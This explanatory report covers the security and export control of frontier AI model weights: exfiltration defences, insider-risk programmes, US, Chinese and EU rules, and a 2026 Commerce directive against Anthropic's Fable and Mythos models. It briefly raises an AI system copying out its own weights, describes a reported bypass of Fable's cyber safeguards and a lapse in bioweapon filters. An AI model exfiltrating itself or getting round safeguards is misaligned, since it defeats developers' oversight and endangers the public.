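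Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary" limits on the rate of outgoing data in May 2025. The company's February 2026 report says that these limits make removing several terabytes slower and easier to detect, but doesn't give the maximum rate. During a theft, a developer would see outgoing traffic stay close to the cap for days without enough customer activity to explain it.

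### Insider-risk programmes and outside testing

Someone with permission to use the weights can get past several of these defences, so developers also have to watch their own staff. For SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees, and screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. Staff also need an easy way to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on cases that ended in a conviction for taking data from an employer, which found that people had noticed something wrong before the arrest in almost 40% of them.

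Thiergart and colleagues go further and propose five levels of vetting. Employees at the top level would go through verified interviews, work in pairs in the most sensitive areas, and accept restrictions that apply after they leave the company. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to exclude a foreign intelligence service's recruits, and they ask whether governments would have to help. Such a programme reduces privacy and trust, and may put off good researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. An AI system might also try to copy out its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat that largely the same controls address.

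Outside testing checks all the other defences. At SL2, an accredited company tries to break in. At SL3, the developer gives an elite team its designs, its code and an employee's login, and pays for a long attempt. At SL4, the testers need experience with intelligence agencies, and the security team must also try to remove weights itself. Testing costs money and creates a security risk, because the testers learn exactly where the developer's weaknesses are. If a test finds nothing, the defences may be good, or the developer may have excluded the weakest parts of its system from the test.

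Some developers also plant fake weights on a server that nobody has reason to open, so that any access raises an alarm. Anthropic included such decoys in plans it published in October 2024. Many of RAND's experts thought them ineffective.

### What developers claim and what outsiders have confirmed

Developers rarely tell the public which attackers they can stop. *Security*, a talk by the SL5 draft's lead author, gives only her own estimate of developers' security levels because no developer had published its level. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for their contributions. Their involvement shows an interest in the top level, but not how close either company is to reaching it.

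Anthropic is unusually specific about which attackers its defences don't cover. It protects its strongest models under a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which aims to stop most attackers who don't work for a state. In its February 2026 report, the company excludes state programmes that specifically target it, along with a small number of non-state groups with similar resources. It writes that defending against these attackers requires investment "beyond what we've currently achieved".

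The standard also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. These are the employees best placed to take a copy. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion the same month it began applying the standard. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so ASL-3 as Anthropic describes it falls short of SL3 on that point, even though many of the individual measures match.

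Anthropic recommends more for the industry than it promises to do itself. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, took effect in February 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy recommends that developers reach RAND's SL4 and protect their weights even from their own chief executives. Anthropic revised the weight-security appendix of its Risk Report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis, identifies models' growing skill at cyber-attacks as the main reason for changes throughout the Risk Report.

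Outsiders have publicly confirmed little of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. The review used public documents, METR's own measurements of the model's abilities and some unpublished text from Anthropic (METR, 2026). It could find weaknesses in the company's argument, but testing whether someone could steal the weights would require an attempted break-in. Anthropic also removes details of its current protections from its published Frontier Safety Roadmap so that attackers can't learn from them, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders relying on the company's own account.

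An error that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows why that is risky, even with an honest developer. The company runs filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The error did not involve weights, but a declared outbound limit could similarly be missing from one connection without anyone noticing.

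### Duties in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by employees or outsiders. Developers choose their own measures, since the law does not prescribe a security level, but they face civil penalties if they don't follow what they published.

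California's law counts a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft by a foreign intelligence service might therefore have nothing to report under that heading until someone was hurt or killed as a result. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but it gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with the 15 days California generally allows.

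The European Union's AI Act directly requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. Developers can sign the July 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of weights, within five days of learning of it, whether or not it has caused injury. This is the stronger approach for protecting weights, because a government that hears about a theft within days may still be able to warn other possible targets.

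### The public record of theft

Few thefts of model weights have been publicly documented. RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time was permanently leaked. It cites press reports about Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers before a copy appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked its model. Both leaks happened after the developer had shared the weights, so better security at its own data centre would not have prevented them.

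Many public accusations of "stealing AI" are not about theft of model weights. In April 2026, the White House accused mainly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns against American models, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes as distillation through proxy accounts. A month earlier, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) reported a leak of Anthropic documents about Mythos. The America First Policy Institute's advocacy brief, *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, lists direct theft separately from distillation, but "AI technology" covers code and chip designs as well as weights.

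The short list is weak evidence that weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and RAND reports that most advanced attackers stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Several national security experts told its researchers that the public never hears about the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know of. Few states may have tried to steal weights, because until recently they could download open models nearly as good as the closed ones. If so, the record is a poor guide to how well today's defences would hold up as the most capable closed models pull ahead or become harder to obtain legally.

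## Requiring a licence to transfer weights: the American and Chinese rules

Developers have ordinary reasons to send weights abroad. A bank may want a model to run on servers in its own country, or a cloud company may want a copy near its customers for faster responses. A licensing rule lets a government decide which of these transfers can go ahead. Its drafters have to settle what counts as a transfer, which recipients and places need permission, what exceptions apply, how officials will normally decide, and whether the rule still binds a copy that has already left the country. The United States issued a rule in January 2025 that settled all of these points, but later abandoned it. China's draft of October 2026 settles only some of them.

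### The American rule: a licence for every country, with a large exception

BIS required a licence for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under ECCN 4E091 to every country, including close allies. It softened this requirement with an exception that covered much of what American developers were likely to do. The worldwide requirement allowed BIS to attach conditions to transfers it did not want to stop.

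The main test was where the recipient company had its headquarters. BIS favoured companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, leaving out Poland and Portugal, for example.

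If the end user or its ultimate parent was headquartered anywhere else, BIS would review the application under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a good reason not to. BIS was more lenient about chips. For most countries outside the favoured group, it would presume approval until the country had used up a fixed allocation. Weights had no allocation, presumably because a quota does little to limit something the recipient can copy.

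The exception, called License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), let a developer send weights to a company from a favoured country without applying for a licence. The company could hold them anywhere except in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The exception therefore covered a copy kept in Kenya by an American cloud company, but not one kept there by a Kenyan cloud company. Companies from favoured countries could also give permanent employees of any nationality access to weights without a licence for the deemed export.

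### Security conditions on storage abroad

The exception applied only if the weights stayed in a facility that met three sets of security requirements. The rule's text imposed this condition even in a favoured country such as Ireland.

The first set covered the whole data centre, which had to meet the standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes.

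The second set concerned the weights themselves, which had to be kept on devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights and limit its outgoing data rate to what its legitimate purpose required. If a thief could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, even at that rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-reviewed program.

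For the one-terabyte model in the earlier calculation, the six-month line is about 0.23 gigabytes an hour, so an interface capped at one gigabyte an hour would have needed the narrow program. But BIS did not set a maximum rate, so an operator with many paying customers could justify a high cap if it built the interface carefully.

The third set covered staff. Operators had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. They also had to run a programme to detect insider threats.

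These conditions may have been the most useful part of the rule. Licensing controls who receives a copy, but most of the danger comes from what happens to the copy afterwards. BIS was using export permission to raise security in places it could not otherwise regulate. But the conditions did not apply to weights that stayed in the United States, so a developer could have protected its best model less strongly at home than the rule required in Ireland.

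### Following the weights abroad

The re-export provisions kept exported weights under American jurisdiction. BIS also used a foreign direct product rule to cover weights that had never been in the United States. Such a rule extends American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology or equipment.

The version for weights was section 734.9(l) of the EAR. Suppose a French company trained a closed model in Paris that was above the 4E091 threshold. The chips in its data centre counted as a major component of the "plant" that produced the weights, so if they were advanced chips subject to the EAR, the weights were too. The company would then have needed an American licence or exception to send its own model to a customer in Brazil, even if no American had worked on it.

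This was a very broad claim of jurisdiction, since most frontier developers outside China train on American-designed chips. BIS could probably have enforced it against companies that wanted to keep buying those chips, but a developer that had smuggled its chips would have been very unlikely to apply for a licence to export the resulting weights.

Another gap concerned foreign companies that rent computers inside the United States. If an American cloud company trains a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign group and hands over the weights in Virginia, the weights have not yet left the country. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, BIS added a new "red flag" for this situation, meaning a warning sign that an exporter is expected to investigate before proceeding. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export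 the model. If so, it had to apply for any licence required or tell the customer to do so. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation.

The warning applied to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the favoured countries. It relied on the customer's answer, and a customer planning to break the law could lie. But it would have left a record of the question, which could help investigators.

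### Objections, non-enforcement and removal

Industry criticised the rule as soon as BIS published it. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes Jason Oxman, head of the trade group Information Technology Industry Council, as saying that global controls threatened to fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. He also said the government had rushed a complex rule without properly consulting companies. Ned Finkle of the chip designer Nvidia said the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would control technology already found in gaming computers.

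When the government announced the rule, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said it took account of both adversaries' capabilities and allies' desire to share in the benefits of AI. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, expected models with significant military uses to emerge as the technology advanced.

Most of these objections concerned chips. Finkle's point about gaming computers does not apply to weights, because BIS had already excluded every model that was openly available or weaker than the best open one. The complaints about consultation and diplomacy apply to the controls on both chips and weights. The control on weights may even have been more insulting to countries outside the favoured group, since their companies faced a presumption of denial from the first copy.

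In May 2025, the Trump administration sided with the critics, and BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS said the rule burdened companies, stifled innovation, and damaged relations with countries it had relegated to a second tier. BIS did not claim that controlling weights was unnecessary or unworkable, and its reasons would not rule out a narrower control.

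After the announcement, sending controlled weights abroad without a licence was still unlawful because the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, but the only agency responsible for enforcing the rule had told its staff to ignore it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to review the announcement. GAO's lawyers concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that it was merely explaining how it would use its discretion. GAO rejected this argument because the promise covered every company and was not a step in any process of consultation.

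The formal removal came 18 months after the announcement, in an interim final rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 and brought into force three days later. Such a rule takes effect before the public has commented on it, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. According to Holland & Knight, the rule deleted ECCN 4E091, section 734.9(l) and the AIA exception. It also ended the approval scheme for foreign data centres, through which BIS had imposed many of its security requirements. BIS replaced the chip controls with new ones, which extend to some rented computing power, but it did not replace the general control on weights.

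### American powers that remain

BIS can still restrict weights without ECCN 4E091. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president, acting mainly through the Commerce Department, to list items and require licences for them. That authority comes from the statute, as GAO explains in the same decision, so BIS could write a new entry for weights without further authority from Congress.

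BIS can also act without a published entry by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for particular transfers. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic was such a letter, and it arrived while BIS was declining to enforce its general rule on weights. A letter can take effect immediately and name a model that no threshold would have covered. But it binds only the company that receives it, and other developers can't tell whether their own models will be next. Under the 2025 rule, developers could at least check the list of favoured countries before signing a contract.

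Older restrictions on end users and end uses also apply. An item without its own entry can still need a licence if the exporter knows it will support a weapons programme, for instance. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, which cuts it off from most controlled American goods. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 warning that a foreign company could be added to the list for training a model on behalf of a Chinese company, if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

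Finally, BIS can attach conditions to chip sales, as it did in January 2026 when it required some Chinese buyers to promise not to pass on weights. All of these powers depend on officials learning about a particular company, customer or use, and none requires a developer to seek permission for an ordinary sale of weights to an ordinary foreign company.

### The Chinese draft: prohibited and restricted models

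China has published a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones, as Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* explains. In 2020 the government added AI algorithms to the catalogue after President Trump threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

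The October 2026 draft would put six AI technologies in the prohibited class and 17 in the restricted class, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The draft can cover a model's weights because of the model's training data or because of its size and capability.

The prohibited class would include models that a company offers as a service after training them on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Models trained on "important data", the next category down, would be in the restricted class. A model would be exempt from the restriction if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer met three further conditions. The developer would have to show that the important data had not substantially improved research on core technologies in the field concerned, that the developer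 had taken the necessary safety measures, and that the model did not reproduce the data in its answers. The restriction also wouldn't apply if anyone could lawfully obtain the important data from public sources.

These entries control a model even if its training data never leaves China. For example, a Chinese hospital group might train a model on patient records that count as important data and sell only the weights to a foreign buyer. The weights may still contain some of the information in those records. The American rule had no equivalent, because it was concerned with what a model could do, whatever data it had been trained on.

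The restricted class covers the "core technologies" of models above the size and capability thresholds described earlier. These include the weights, several kinds of know-how, and key checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. If checkpoints were not covered, a developer could export a copy saved shortly before the end of training and let the buyer finish it.

### What China would treat as an export

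The Chinese commerce ministry's basic test for an export is whether restricted technology leaves China. A spokesperson said in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that putting a restricted model on servers in another country is an export, but selling customers abroad access to it is not. The spokesperson's answer covered access through a website, an app, online software or an application programming interface (a connection that lets a customer's software send questions to the model).

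A developer can export a model without giving up ownership of it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a foreign customer with permission to run the weights has obtained the technology, even if the contract leaves all the intellectual property with the Chinese company. A Chinese company that moves a model to its own servers abroad is also exporting it, even though no one else receives the model.

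The spokesperson's exclusion for online services covered models in the restricted class. There is some doubt about whether it also applies to a model trained on core data, which the draft puts in the prohibited class because a company trained it on such data and then offered it as a service. A developer could reasonably read the draft either way, so the ministry will need to clarify it.

China promises "automatic licensing" for several kinds of export, including open-source releases, computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards. The ministry says such exports can generally proceed as soon as the company files. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that this easier treatment applies to the restricted class and that China has not yet published all the details.

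The draft stops applying to a model's weights once they are public. The first release of a restricted open-weight model still counts as an export, but the developer would need only the automatic licence. The government would learn about a major release before or as it happened. If "automatic" means that officials can't refuse, this is little more than a duty to notify them, but if they can hold up a filing, China could stop its strongest open models from being released.

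The American rule ranked countries, whereas the Chinese ministry says that its draft isn't directed at any country. It promises more help for exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for sharing technology and building capacity, so some recipients may still be treated more favourably than others. The ministry's explanation contains nothing like the American presumptions of approval and denial, and an applicant for an ordinary licence has little guidance on how officials will decide.

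It is also hard to tell which officials will matter most. The commerce and science ministries issue the catalogue together, but ChinaTalk describes a balance of power between provincial and central authorities over licences. A province might be more sympathetic than a ministry in Beijing to a local company that wants to expand abroad.

### Registration since 16 October

China's prohibitions and licence requirements are still proposals, but a registration requirement took effect on the day it published them. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry. This also applies to exports that companies had started but not finished by 16 October.

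MOFCOM requires registration for transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and changes that give a foreign party ownership or control of technology in China. The ministry can add other situations by notice. Companies must name both parties and state the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price.

The third situation is a response to Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. The Chinese government forced the companies to undo the deal after a security review. ChinaTalk thinks that similar deals would in future need an export licence, and that moving a company's headquarters would not free it from Chinese jurisdiction.

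None of the three situations covers a foreign customer that passes its copy to another foreign company. The American rule covered such transfers through its re-export provisions. Under the current Chinese system, the ministry knows who first received the weights and for what purpose, but the developer would have to control any later transfer through its contract with the customer.

On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster China Central Television reported that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) describes this as approval, but the post it quotes says only that the companies completed registration and "the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use". Registering fulfils a duty to inform the ministry and does not show that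 either company would get a licence under the final rules.

Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) adds that the report did not identify any model version, destination or individual authorisation, so it is difficult to know what the companies registered. Neither had a model on ChinaTalk's October list of models above two trillion parameters, so they may have registered a new model, one that qualified on rank, or something that did not strictly need registration. The episode shows that companies could complete the process within six days, but it may be weaker evidence of how the system treats a company that the government does not want to advertise.

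The consultation closed on 15 November. The additions were still proposals when the state-run newspaper Global Times later defended them in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026).

### The argument over the Chinese draft

Critics abroad worry that the draft will restrict access to Chinese models that foreign companies rely on. Chinese developers have attracted users partly by letting them download and adapt models, which customers of closed American models usually can't do. A licence requirement for new weights could make this access less dependable, even if the government grants most licences.

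The ministry replies that most AI technology will remain free to export and that its measures are "precise and limited". Global Times accuses critics of dwelling on the controls and ignoring what remains open. The government also claims to have listened to companies before publishing. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) cites two lawyers who compared the draft with a version from several months earlier and found that the newer text reflected several of the companies' concerns.

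The reply is fair about ordinary AI products but less convincing about the largest models, because the draft is aimed at them and their developers don't yet know how automatic licensing will work. Some companies had already become more cautious by November. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks. The timing suggests the draft had some influence. But Alibaba may also have wanted to earn more by selling access, and Tencent and Moonshot had safety reasons to weaken these abilities whatever the export rules.

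### One deployment under both rules

Suppose a bank in Nairobi wants to use a model that is above both the American and Chinese thresholds and whose weights are not public. The bank has no foreign parent, and Kenya is neither on the American list of favoured countries nor under an American arms embargo. The developer could serve the bank from servers in its home country, keep a copy of the model on its own servers in Kenya, rent servers there from a Kenyan cloud company, or give the bank a copy.

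| Arrangement | American developer under the January 2025 rule, had BIS enforced it | Chinese developer under the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the bank from home | No licence | Not an export of the model |
| Developer's own servers in Kenya | AIA exception, if the site meets the security conditions | Export, probably with an automatic licence |
| Servers rented from a Kenyan cloud company | Probably a licence, with a presumption of denial | Export; automatic licensing uncertain |
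| Bank receives its own copy | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Export, with an ordinary licence |

The Chinese entries are for a model in the restricted class. The developer could not send a copy to Kenya at all if it had trained the model on core data.

The two governments would reach similar results for different reasons. BIS would ask who held the copy and how well they protected it. If a British group owned the bank, the AIA exception would let the bank have the weights, provided that its servers met the security conditions. Under China's published explanations, who owns the bank makes no difference. The ministry gives easier treatment to a company's "own cloud" abroad and other arrangements where the risk is "relatively controllable", so a Chinese developer would want to show that it still controlled the servers. The rented servers are a difficult case because the developer runs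 the model but another company physically holds the machines.

The rules also differ if the bank later sends its copy to a contractor in Dubai. The American rule would have required a new licence or exception for the re-export. To prevent the transfer, a Chinese developer would have to forbid it in its contract with the bank, and a court might not enforce that term.

Today the American developer would normally need no licence for any of the four arrangements, unless BIS had sent it a letter or the bank was a prohibited customer. The Chinese developer must register before it gives the bank a copy, because it is licensing the technology for use abroad. It is less clear whether the developer must register before moving the model to its own servers in Kenya, where no other company receives a licence. Akin considers it unsettled which activities need registration, and a cautious company would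 probably register anyway.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

When BIS created ECCN 4E091 in January 2025, the export control lists of the European Union and the United Kingdom had no entry for model weights. Both lists draw heavily on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states agree on arms and dual-use items that each will control under its own law, and the Wassenaar list had no such entry either. Governments revise these lists regularly, so an exporter should check the current versions. An unlisted item can still need a licence in Europe if, for example, the authorities tell the exporter that it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

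The lack of a shared Wassenaar entry weakened the American control. Without section 734.9(l), a customer whom BIS had refused could have gone to a European developer with an equally capable model, and BIS could not have blocked the transfer. A common entry would be less provocative than applying American law to French models, but Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block it. Allied governments that wanted to control weights together would probably have to agree on the terms among themselves and then add them to their national control lists.

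## Deciding whether remote use counts as a transfer

Most people who use a frontier model never receive a copy of it. When someone in Toronto types a question, a data centre in Virginia runs the model and sends back text. The weights stay in Virginia, so a licensing rule for weights doesn't apply. But the user can still use the model, for instance to find flaws in other people's software, which may be all they would want the weights for.

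A government that wants to control this exchange has to decide what is being exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and access to the running model. A control on weights would affect hardly anyone except the developer's own staff. A control on dangerous content would depend on filters that can separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. A control on access is easy to state, but BIS had told companies for years that access to software over a network was not an export.

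### What BIS told cloud companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its position in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's questions about how the rules apply. The 2009 opinion answered five questions about cloud computing, where a provider rents out processing power over a network, including whether the provider had to ask about a customer's nationality. According to DeButts (2014), BIS's position is that renting out computing capacity is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) as long as the provider does not itself export controlled software or technology. If a customer uses the rented machine to send controlled files abroad, the customer is the exporter. The provider does not have to monitor its servers for such exports, but BIS will hold it responsible for anything it does know.

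In 2011, BIS decided that a provider didn't need deemed export licences for foreign technicians who maintain its servers and might see customers' controlled technology. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS did not address what happens when the provider itself releases controlled technology to other foreign nationals.

Of the three Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opinions, the 2014 one covers the situation closest to a hosted AI model. BIS (2014) was responding to a question about online stores whose customers use all of a program's features in the cloud without downloading it. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, reads the three opinions as consistently holding that remote access to software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

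The BIS opinions fit a hosted model fairly well, because its customers also use a program without receiving it. But BIS was thinking of ordinary software, such as an accounting program, which can't explain how to make something on the control list. A capable model might write instructions that an engineer would need a licence to email abroad. The opinions therefore support the view that access to a model is not an export, but they don't settle whether a particular answer from the model could be one.

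### The June 2026 directive, by date

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Within days, officials learned of a way around the safeguards. Rozenshtein gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He also said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon operable. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

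Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much more limited technique. As the company understood it, the technique consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere, including inside the United States, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

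For this purpose, a foreign national is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so Anthropic's researchers on work visas were also covered. Rozenshtein points out that barring them could remove some of the people needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice. Internet addresses and payment cards suggest where people are and where they bank, but don't show their citizenship. Another law firm, HSF Kramer, reports on Mondaq that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day, including American customers, although the restriction was on foreigners.

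On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. Fable stayed under the full requirement, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, to users officials had approved. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

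On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on both models in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that in return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

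Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The licence requirement had applied to it for 18 days.

Mythos returned on different terms. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that selected American organisations could use it with government approval. Anthropic said it would coordinate with officials before extending access to more American and foreign partners in Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. The withdrawal of 30 June had also removed the licence requirement for Mythos, so the limit on access rested on an understanding between the company and the government. A foreign bank seeking access in July could not apply for a licence or consult published criteria.

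### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

Mayer Brown (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

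It is unclear what "technology" the department was controlling. Under the EAR's definition, technology must be needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter named the models themselves, but Lutnick did not identify any such item. The definition mentions "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to 1996 or earlier, long before it could have referred to AI chatbots.

Rozenshtein suggests a possible way around this problem. The EAR already covers some equipment and software for cyber-attacks, so an answer explaining how to use them might itself count as "technology" under those rules. The developer clearly releases each answer to the user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention individual answers. A ban on all access also covers answers that the model has not produced and may never produce.

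If the model is the technology, the department has to show that access "releases" it. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Fable user sees the model's replies but not its weights, architecture or code. The department's best response is probably that a customer can copy much of the model's skill through distillation.

The Harvard Law Review compares distillation with working back from object code to source code. An expert can sometimes do the latter, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. That is a good argument against treating remote use by foreigners inside the United States as a deemed export. It is weaker for users abroad, because sending a controlled program overseas is an export even if only the object code is sent. The risk of distillation might justify restricting a customer who sends millions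 of questions, but the June letter applied equally to someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for software that is already widely available. This defence seems risky because, to claim that it had distributed Fable to the public, Anthropic would have to argue that giving people access amounts to giving them the model, which is close to the government's theory.

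The worldwide scope is harder to defend. Section 744.22 covers particular countries, but the letter also applied to a Canadian in Montreal. The department could reply that a customer anywhere might share an account with someone in China, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But that reply would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any useful online service. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* contrasts the letter with BIS's usual practice of requiring licences for dealings with specific parties, often as a first step towards a public rule.

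On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't necessarily need one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be an adequate answer for section 744.22, but it doesn't settle whether the department complied with section 4817.

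The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and it would have been largely unnecessary if the department was right. Together with the three advisory opinions, it suggests that both Congress and BIS had understood remote access to be outside the existing rules, although only one chamber had passed it and legislatures sometimes restate a power to end an argument about it. The department would probably have had trouble persuading a court that the existing rules covered remote access.

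No court ruled on the matter. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion asked the judge to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against enforcement. Legion argued, among other things, that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Anthropic was not a party to the case and negotiated with the department instead of suing.

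Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had dropped its claims after the department withdrew the controls. The government therefore kept an untested power. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked what would stop officials from doing the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

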